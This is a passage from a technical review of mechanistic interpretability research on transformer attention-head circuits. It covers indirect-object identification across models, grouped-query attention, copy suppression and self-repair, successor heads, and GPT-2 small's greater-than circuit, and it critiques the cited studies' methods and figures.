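| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover (top five) | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition (top five) | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Pythia 1B depends most on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name movers. Xu concludes that the same procedure for finding circuits works across models, but the circuits it finds differ. Pythia's head 13.1 gives the indirect object about 20 times as much attention as the subject, a higher ratio than for any head in the other two models, but removing it along with four similar heads did not hurt performance.

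Some of the comparisons are weaker than they appear. Xu first compared each result with a single random set of heads. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads, removing the random set happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the advantage of the chosen heads as infinite. With ten random sets, removing them lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, and the advantage fell to a ratio of 4.8. The paper's later classification of results still lists the advantage as infinite.

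These ratios also exaggerate differences between models, because they become very large when the random average is close to zero. OLMoE's name movers have a ratio of 34, seven times that of OLMo's S-inhibition heads. The two effects are much closer when measured in standard deviations of the random results, at 3.4 and 2.7. Xu does not report a ten-set comparison for the largest effect in the table, the 82-point drop in Pythia.

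Xu's baseline for GPT-2 is also a problem. Xu reports that a model labelled "GPT-2 small" prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts and therefore cannot do the task. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and Zhang and colleagues 99.5%. Xu's prompts follow much the same template, so the wording is unlikely to explain the gap. An earlier paper by Xu used a GPT-2-style model of the same size, and the 57% might come from that model. Whatever the cause, the figure does not support the claim that models can do the task only from around a billion parameters. The discrepancy does not directly affect the results for the three larger models, which preferred the right name on nearly every prompt.

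### The other nine combinations

Xu ran the same kind of test on three more tasks. In greater-than, the model must complete a range of years with a later year. In successor, it must give the next item in an ordered series, such as the days of the week. In variable binding, it is told which cities two people live in and must say where one of them lives. For each task, Xu chose five "task heads" whose attention pattern seemed to suit the task. The table shows the main changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

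| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Task heads −69 | Task heads −1 | Previous-token −6, task heads −5 |
| Successor | Task heads −38, previous-token −28 | Task heads −81 | Previous-token −58, task heads −2 |
| Variable binding | Task heads +37, induction −14 | Previous-token −32, task heads −27 | Previous-token −38, task heads −9 |

Xu writes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same most important group of heads with a similar effect. Most of those pairs involve different tasks, which would be expected to need different heads. The informative comparisons are between models on the same task. On variable binding, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points, which looks like a match.

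Some effects also don't show up in accuracy. On the greater-than task, removing OLMo's task heads barely changed its accuracy but reduced the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years from 5.0 to 3.0. The heads contribute to the model's preference for valid years, even though it would usually answer correctly without them.

OLMo's 81-point drop on the successor task is hard to interpret because all five task heads are in layer 0. Removing five random heads from that layer caused an average drop of 57.5 points. Early heads process the input for the whole model, so removing almost any of them can ruin the answer.

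Removing Pythia's five task heads raised its accuracy on variable binding from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output interferes with the task. Removing five other heads, chosen after excluding heads of this type, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding first-token heads failed in OLMo, where some of them help with the task. Xu therefore recommends ablating each candidate head separately to distinguish those that help from those that interfere.

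OLMoE depends most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks, and Xu proposes that models with expert networks build many of their circuits on these heads. The evidence so far is weak. On variable binding, OLMo, which has no expert networks, also depends most on previous-token heads. On greater-than, the previous-token heads lead the task heads by only 1.4 points, and the order reverses when the effect is measured by logit difference. The successor task is the only clear case, and it comes from a single model. Xu suggests testing other models with expert networks, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

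### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, attributes differences between models to one feature of their design. In the standard form of attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values. With $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, query head $i$ computes

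$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},\qquad r=\frac{h}{n_{kv}},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of a head and $\lfloor i/r\rfloor$ means $i/r$ rounded down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so $r$ is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head, and 6 to 11 share the second. Each query head can still attend to different positions, because its queries are its own. The purpose of sharing is to save memory, since the model has to store keys and values for all the earlier tokens.

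Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models by ablating heads in order of importance and counting how many it took to eliminate 80% of the model's performance. A small number suggests that the circuit is concentrated in a few heads. In the factual-recall task, models had to complete prompts such as "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One version used the facts that each model could recall, and another used only facts that all three models in the family could recall.

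| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts shared by the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No measurable induction | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the families is consistent, and size explains little of it. Three confounds cast doubt on Venkatesh's conclusion that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits and may make large models easier to study than researchers had assumed.

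The most serious problem with this comparison is that one ablation removes more in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because zeroing a shared value in Qwen2.5 affects every query head that uses it. In all three Qwen2.5 models, the five highest-ranked heads on the indirect-object task share one key-value head (in Qwen2.5-1.5B, they are heads 0.6 to 0.10). A single Qwen2.5 ablation in the table therefore disables six or seven query heads, more than the two to five that Pythia needed. On induction, the two to six ablations in Qwen2.5 could disable up to 14 query heads in the smallest model and up to 36 and 42 in the other two. Pythia's counts of 22 and 28 fall within that range. Ablating the output of one query head at a time would show whether the circuits in Qwen2.5 are more concentrated than those in Pythia.

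The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, which is the second confound. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that separating the causes would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The factual prompts also differed, with Pythia given sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 given questions to answer.

The third is that removing a layer-0 head may damage everything the model does. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same layer-0 key-value head was the most important one for both naming the indirect object and recalling facts. A component that two such different tasks need may only prepare the input for later layers. Venkatesh used heads from other layers as controls, and removing those did no harm, but a fair control would have to come from layer 0. Xu found that removing random layer-0 heads severely damaged OLMo. The induction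 result avoids this problem, since the heads with the strongest induction pattern in the larger Qwen2.5 models are mostly in the middle layers.

The counts are fragile in other ways. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 ablations on one set of facts and 93 on another, so the number depends heavily on the prompts even within one model. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper gives eight ablations in its text but one in its table. On the indirect-object task, the Pythia models started with logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 4.0 for Pythia 1B in Xu's tests, so a very small change was enough to remove 80% of the difference.

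Venkatesh's failure to find an induction circuit in Pythia-160M also conflicts with the results of Tigges and colleagues, who found induction heads in that model's indirect-object circuit. Venkatesh's own results show a head in layer 8 with a strong induction attention pattern. But the model's loss on the test sequences was much worse than chance, which suggests that something about those prompts disrupted its predictions. The test may have failed to elicit induction from a model capable of it.

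### Whether the results conflict

Two models can use the same algorithm, with heads in the same roles, and still depend most on different parts of the circuit. Suppose that in both, S-inhibition heads steer name movers, but one has backup name movers and the other has backup S-inhibition heads. Removing the name movers would do little harm in the first model and a lot in the second. Tigges et al. and Zhang et al. tested whether heads with the expected roles exist and feed one another. Xu measured how much accuracy falls when a group is removed, which also depends on how well the rest of the model compensates. Venkatesh measured how few removals break the model, but did not examine what the heads do.

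Xu's results on Pythia 1B can be compared directly with those of Tigges and colleagues, who studied Pythia models in a range of sizes that includes 1B. In that range, name movers and copy-suppression heads supplied over 70% of the heads' direct effect on the answer, while Xu found that removing the name movers did no harm. Both can be true if other heads compensate. When Xu removed the S-inhibition heads alone, accuracy fell by 33 points. When Xu removed the name movers as well, it fell by 53 points, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The name movers evidently contribute, even though removing them alone has no harmful effect.

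Differences in metric explain more of the disagreement. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. By logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues used, these heads matter in all three of Xu's models. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure for OLMoE because its top prediction was often not a name. Before any ablation, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so the 26-point gain in accuracy from removing its previous-token heads must come almost entirely from the right name overtaking words other than the wrong name.

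Xu's groups may also mix heads with different roles, because an attention pattern doesn't always identify a head's role. Negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the indirect object just as name movers do, and copy-suppression heads can attend to the subject just as S-inhibition heads do. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit, as copy-suppression heads do, rather than redirecting the name movers. Path patching from these heads to the name movers would show which description is right.

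Pythia 1B's previous-token heads are harder to reconcile with the original circuit. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute through the induction heads, but in Pythia 1B removing the induction heads lowered performance by 1 point, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 82. Removing the same previous-token heads had no effect on the greater-than task, so the ablation does not simply break the model. Their output must reach the answer by another route, which Xu did not trace. If later work confirms the effect, Pythia 1B has connections that GPT-2 small's circuit does not include, even if the later steps are the same.

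## Heads that suppress copying and heads that take over

GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit includes two classes of heads that are not part of its three-step procedure. Negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, and backup name movers do little until the regular name movers, which copy the answer, are removed. Both can distort ablation experiments, because removing another head changes what they do.

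### Copy suppression in head 10.7

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text and found that its main role is to suppress copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word that has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

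To see how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text, the head attended strongly to that token, and the token's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

The head's QK matrix directs its attention to tokens that the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues tested this in the weights. They used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and the first MLP's output for each token as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, the query matched the token's own key better than any other. Because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the head might simply have been matching identical tokens, but the match was much weaker when the query represented the current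 token instead of a predicted one.

The OV matrix of head 10.7 lowers the logit of whichever token the head attends to, whereas a copying head raises it. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit is among the ten that fall most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues reduced the head to these two functions. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the logit of the token it came from. They then compared this reduced head with a mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

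$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions over OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1% of its effect, and restricting only which tokens it writes about preserved 95.2%.

The 95.2% figure overstates how well the head's attention is understood. The restriction selects which tokens may contribute, but their attention weights still come from the model. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

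Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 works against the right answer on the names task. The name movers promote "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. On repeated random tokens, it also lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote. A single general function can therefore look like a different specialised function in each task.

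It is less clear why such heads form. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. In line with this, removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident overall to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect, and that the head may instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

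### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer. In the intact model, four of these heads had resembled name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had favoured the subject, "John".

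Both the negative heads and the backup heads compensate for missing name movers. The negative heads attend to "Mary" more when the name movers promote it, so they suppress it less when the name movers are gone. The backup heads copy "Mary" more without the name movers, because the name movers' promotion of "Mary" otherwise makes them attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads.

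When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents a prediction of "Mary" from the signal reaching the backup heads, most of the heads still compensated. This suggests that they do not simply respond to whether "Mary" is already the likely answer. We don't know what they respond to instead.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that backup heads are not dedicated spares. These heads also copy names in some ordinary text, and start copying names on this task if they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Rushing and Nanda propose that an early layer writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply one does so and signals that it has been supplied. If that head is missing, a later one responds to the original signal. They call this account speculative, and note that previous-token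 and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

### How compensation misleads a circuit search

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right token's logit. Ablating the head also changes what later components do, so the logit may fall by less than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

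where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0, but ablating it lowers the right token's logit by only 0.5, from 15.0 to 14.5. Self-repair is then −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. It might arise as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Source | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
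| Backup head | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Suppression head | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Later MLPs | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Normalisation | – | – | +0.3 |
| Total | | | −0.5 |

The changes in the heads and MLPs bring the logit to 14.2. The remaining 0.3 comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. If the ablation makes that measure 2% smaller, every logit grows by about 2%, and 14.2 becomes 14.5.

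A search that ranks heads by the damage from ablating them would give the main head a score of 0.5. A head with a direct effect of only 0.8 and no self-repair would rank above it. With a cutoff of 0.6, the search would discard the main head, even though it contributes most to the answer. It would also discard the backup head, which contributes only 0.1 in the intact model, and the suppression head, whose removal raises the logit.

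A greedy search like ACDC's might also remove the main head first and then have to keep the backup head. The resulting circuit would show how the model works without its main head, not how it normally works.

Rushing and Nanda expect such errors to be limited in practice. A circuit search only has to decide whether each component belongs, and the most important components matter so much more than the rest that partial self-repair rarely hides them, though it can still cause mistakes about borderline components. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with the name movers by first path patching each head's direct route to the output, which prevents later heads from compensating.

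### Self-repair beyond the names task

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

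McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

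Part of this compensation came from MLPs. In the intact model, late MLPs often lower the logit of the top prediction, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After they ablated an attention layer that promoted that prediction, the MLPs lowered its logit less. Attention layers provided more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but when it was layer 23 of 32, almost all came from MLPs.

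Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text. The models they tested included three sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers.

The amount of self-repair varied too much to summarize as one percentage. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the original direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. These experiments measured only direct contributions to the output, so they do not show whether models compensate for lost information that other heads would have used, such as the position that S-inhibition heads pass to name movers.

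### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Some self-repair involves no component taking over. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers that normalisation divides by before and after the ablation. If $S'$ is smaller than $S$, the first term raises a positive logit and offsets part of the loss. The right token's logit is usually much larger than one head's direct effect, so even a small change in scale matters.

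In Pythia-160M, attention and MLPs run in parallel within each layer, so only normalisation can compensate for removing a head in the last layer. When Rushing and Nanda removed head 11.2, $S'$ was smaller than $S$ on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a by-product of the ablation, especially zero ablation.

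Across models and in many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% so that extreme cases wouldn't dominate the average.

They also traced the MLPs' contribution to individual neurons in the final layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron offset at least 10% of the chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons normally suppressed the correct token and did so less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

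The percentages for suppression heads, normalisation and MLPs are not shares of a single total for self-repair, so they cannot be added. The 39% for negative heads is a share of the compensation on one task, while the 30% for normalisation is a share of direct effects on ordinary text. The 70% in the Chinchilla-type model combines attention and MLPs after a whole layer is removed.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

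Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, construct an example in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same zero gradient and the same zero effect when ablated. No score based only on those measurements can distinguish them. Their method, CoAx, therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads. For candidate $u$ and main heads $S$, the score is

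$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}})-\mathcal{E}(z_0-z_{\{u\}}),$$

where $z_0$ is the intact model's logits and $z_M$ its logits after ablating the set $M$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. A high score means that the candidate matters more once the main heads are gone.

In GPT-2 small, zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight published backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best standard attribution method on the intact model and 75.8% for measuring effects only after removing the name movers.

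CoAx identifies the backups less cleanly than those figures suggest. Only four of the eight were among its top eight candidates, and six were in the top 20. A much simpler method, which looks for heads whose output size rises and falls with that of the name movers, scored 93% without removing anything. The proof does not rule this out because it covers only scores that consider each component separately.

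The controls are more convincing. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the score fell to 40%, below chance. Holding normalisation constant raised the score to 98.3%, so changes in scale did not create the signal. They also removed the name movers while holding the outputs of CoAx's top eight heads fixed, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight published backups. The published list may therefore omit some compensating heads, as we would expect if negative heads also contribute.

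Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six other families, but with induction heads instead of name movers. They removed the main induction heads and checked whether adding the heads CoAx selected to an incomplete circuit made it respond more like the full model. The selected heads worked better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Several induction heads working in parallel could explain this result, and it does not show that these models have backup name movers.

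### How many models show each pattern

The evidence for suppression and self-repair comes from different tests on different sets of models.

| Pattern | Models | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppressing attention in the weights | 2: GPT-2 small and medium | Match between a predicted token and its earlier occurrence |
| Copy suppression in behaviour | GPT-2 small and several Pythia models | Heads that lower the logits of earlier names |
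| Backup name movers | 1: GPT-2 small | Path patching after ablating the name movers |
| Hydra effect between layers | 1: a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model | Ablating whole layers on factual prompts |
| Self-repair after losing one head | At least 6, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B | Resampling single heads on ordinary text |
| Self-repair through normalisation | Several; isolated in Pythia-160M | Change in scale after ablating a head |
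| Self-repair by MLP neurons | 4: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama-7B | Change in each neuron's direct effect |
| Heads that help complete an induction circuit | 8, from six families other than GPT-2 | Adding them to an incomplete circuit |

In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose weights best matched the copy-suppression pattern were among the three that worked most strongly against the correct name. McDougall and colleagues found weaker cases in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices and was trained without dropout. Copy suppression therefore doesn't require a shared matrix or dropout, although a shared matrix might explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 models.

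## Successor heads and the greater-than circuit

A successor head attends to a token in an ordered series and raises the logit of the next item, so it promotes "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday" and "4" when it attends to "3". Name movers and induction heads instead copy the token they attend to, and copy-suppression heads lower its logit. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found successor heads in three model families by testing their weights. A test on weights is easy to repeat in many models, but it cannot show that a model relies on the head or that the surrounding components are the same in each model.

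### A test on the weights

To see what a head would do with "Monday", Gould and colleagues follow one short path through the model:

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,t).$$

Here $t$ is the token, $W_E$ the embedding, $\text{MLP}_0$ the first MLP and $W_U$ the unembedding. As in the weight tests on copy-suppression head 10.7, the path includes the first MLP because that layer works much like a second stage of the embedding.

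The head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes. The tokens come from eight series: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head that scores above one half counts as a successor head.

Successor heads occur in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families. They are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, head 12.0 scores eight times as high as the next-highest head. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL have successor heads, but GPT-2 Large does not. Unlike induction heads, successor heads did not appear abruptly during training.

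The head contributes something that the first MLP does not. When Gould and colleagues decoded the first MLP's output directly, they got the next member of the series less than 1% of the time and mostly got common continuations, such as "time" after "first". Many successor heads also incremented Roman numerals, which were not among the eight series, but the one in the original Llama-7B did not.

The test compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head could pass while promoting an unrelated word more strongly. It also assumes that the head attends to "Monday", which depends on the QK matrix and the prompt.

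### Features for the last digit

A head that increments days, months and numbers with one matrix presumably reads something they share. Gould and colleagues looked for it in the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP. They trained two linear maps to split each token's vector into a part for its position in the series and a part for the series itself. Adding the position part of "February" to the series part of "Monday" should then give "Tuesday", the second day. On pairs of tokens held out from training, the recombined vector always decoded to the right token.

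The head itself was less reliable on these recombined vectors, producing the right successor for 90% of the held-out pairs but for only 12.5% when the position came from a Roman numeral. The learned split therefore captures something the series share, but it doesn't exactly match the information the head uses.

Gould and colleagues got a more detailed picture from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a larger set. For each number, they found the direction whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. On average, 58.5% of the numbers ending in a given digit shared this direction. They call the ten directions, one for each last digit, mod-10 features and label them $f_0$ to $f_9$. The feature $f_2$ is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February", "second" and "twelve".

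Autoencoders can find patterns that the model does not use, so the researchers looked for the same structure in other ways. They trained a linear classifier on numerals alone to read the last digit, and it was right for 94 of 102 number words, ordinals, days, months and Roman numerals. Its directions closely resembled the autoencoder's. Several neurons in the first MLP also fired at every tenth number. The researchers then tested whether months and days follow their own cycles of 12 and 7. A classifier for remainders modulo 12 placed 8 of the 12 months correctly, compared with 10 for the last-digit classifier, and one for remainders modulo 7 got every day wrong.

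If the features encode the last digit, exchanging one for another should change the head's answer. Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth" and computed

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{“fifth”})-k f_5+k f_7,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the edit. The head should now treat the input as "seventh" and promote "eighth", which it did. When the new digit was at least as large as the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They mostly failed in the other direction. In two-thirds of the attempts to lower the last digit of a number in the twenties, the result was ten too high. The edits did not work for days or letters.

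The failures occur because the head's weights favour all later members of a series over earlier ones, not just the next member, while the mod-10 features have no such bias. The head must therefore use other information about size that these features leave out. The edits also changed only the input to an isolated path through the weights, so they show how the head would respond to a different vector but not how the whole model would.

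Fewer models provide evidence for the features than for the heads. Gould and colleagues show the mod-10 pattern in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and a retrained version of GPT-2 medium. Three models are too few to support their conclusion that successor heads use similar features in every case.

### What the head does on ordinary text

To find out when Pythia-1.4B uses head 12.0, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages from its training data. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and looked at which predictions got worse. Of the added loss, 38.2% came from cases where the correct token was the successor of one the head attended to. About another third came from copying, predicting a later item in a sequence other than the next one, and completing acronyms. For example, the head helps to predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The head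 therefore has several functions, and the term "successor head" describes only the most common one.

Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list or a series of citations. Head 12.0 had the largest direct effect of any head on the right answer in all 64. The researchers describe this as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists, but the result only ranks the heads by direct effect, and the model might still number the list correctly without head 12.0.

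### How GPT-2 small picks a later year

The preference for later members of a series also helps with a related task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this task. They chose years that the tokenizer splits into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so that the model only has to supply the last two digits.

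With many acceptable answers, a logit difference between two tokens would be a poor metric. If the start year ends in $s$ and the model gives the two-digit number $y$ a probability of $p_y$, the probability difference is

$$\sum_{y>s}p_y-\sum_{y\le s}p_y.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A model that puts 0.90 probability on later years and 0.05 on the rest scores 0.85. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts, and its most likely completion was always a valid year.

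For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that receives this signal should promote any year after 01, including many that are too early. Using path patching back from the output, they identified the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11) and head 9.1 as the main direct contributors. The MLPs at the end of the prompt have no direct access to the start year, so the researchers patched the routes into them and found six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

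The heads in the circuit attend to the start year and write it to the final position. In the outputs that Hanna and colleagues decoded, the heads promote "32" most. Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. Induction heads make sense here because the prompt has the form "17 32 … 17", and an induction head would attend to the token after the first "17".

A war that starts in 1732 should end later, so copying the start year would give the wrong answer. The MLPs compute which years are later. The table shows how much performance fell when one route out of an MLP carried the signal from the corrupted prompt.

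| MLP layer | Effect of its output on the years | Loss through direct route | Loss through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No greater-than pattern | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the next 50 years | Not reported | None possible |

No single neuron can make this comparison, because each neuron always raises or lowers the scores of the same years, and the input changes only the size of the effect. Several neurons together can approximate it. In an invented example, one neuron lowers the scores of all years up to 30 and is active only if the start year is 30 or later, and another does the same for 60. A start year of 45 activates only the first, and a start year of 70 activates both. With enough such neurons, the cutoff would fall close to the start year. The real neurons are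 less tidy, but together the ten most important ones in layer 10 roughly compute greater-than.

The probability difference was 0.727, or about 89% of the full model's, when every path outside the circuit carried the corrupted signal. It fell to −0.366 when only the circuit carried that signal, so the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones. The circuit is therefore mostly sufficient for the task, and the model cannot do the task properly without it.

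It is less clear how the MLPs represent the years. The vectors they receive lie in order of start year, a seemingly convenient format for comparing numbers, but removing the dimensions with this ordering made little difference. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only to 0.647.

### Where the greater-than circuit applies

Hanna and colleagues also ran the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance when an event "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9% for a range of prices. For a rising list of numbers it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

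GPT-2 small also uses this circuit when given the year an event ended and prompted for the year it started, and wrongly predicts a later year. It makes the same mistake with years BC. But on "17YY is smaller than 17", with digits in place of YY, it relies on other components and repeats the number. The circuit responds to certain contexts in which a larger number usually follows, and is not a general ability to compare numbers. Hanna and colleagues place it between memorisation and generalisation, since the MLPs could be looking up which years come after each start year.

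### Numerals, number words and months

Both of these lines of work involve head 9.1 of GPT-2 small. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found it in the circuits for continuing series of numerals, number words and months. Their prompts placed each series among other words, as in "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". They corrupted the prompts by replacing the ordered members with random members of the same series. They removed components as long as the logit difference between the next member and the last one shown stayed above 80% of the full model's, then traced the connections between the remaining components.

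Four heads matter in all three circuits. Head 0.1 is one of the duplicate-token heads from the indirect-object circuit. Head 4.4 attends from one member of an ordered series to earlier ones, but does not show this pattern for numerals in random order. Head 7.11 moves information about the series to the last token, where head 9.1 attends strongly to the most recent member. Lan and colleagues think that the MLP in layer 9 does most of the incrementing. When they decoded the residual stream layer by layer, they usually got a member already in the prompt at points before that MLP, and the next member of the series after it.

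To test how interchangeable the circuits are, they ran each one on every task. The table gives the share of the full model's logit difference that each circuit recovered.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

Each circuit scores close to 80% on its own task because the search stops at about that score. The scores on the other tasks are more informative. The circuits for numerals and number words can both continue months, but the months circuit does badly on the other two series. The tasks therefore share some components but not a whole circuit. The months circuit also includes head 10.7, which is known to suppress copying. Its inclusion fits that role because the wrong answer in the metric is the last month in the prompt.

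A weight test and an ablation gave different results for head 9.1. Lan and colleagues used a stricter weight test than Gould and colleagues, requiring the successor's logit to be among the five highest in the whole vocabulary. The head passed for 87% of numerals and 91% of number words, but it did not promote month names when given a month. For "August", it promoted "eighth" and "ninth". Yet removing the head from the full model reduced performance on months by 44% and on numerals by only 9%. The model seems to have other components that can replace the head on numerals. For months, the head may supply a position in the year that later components convert into a month name.

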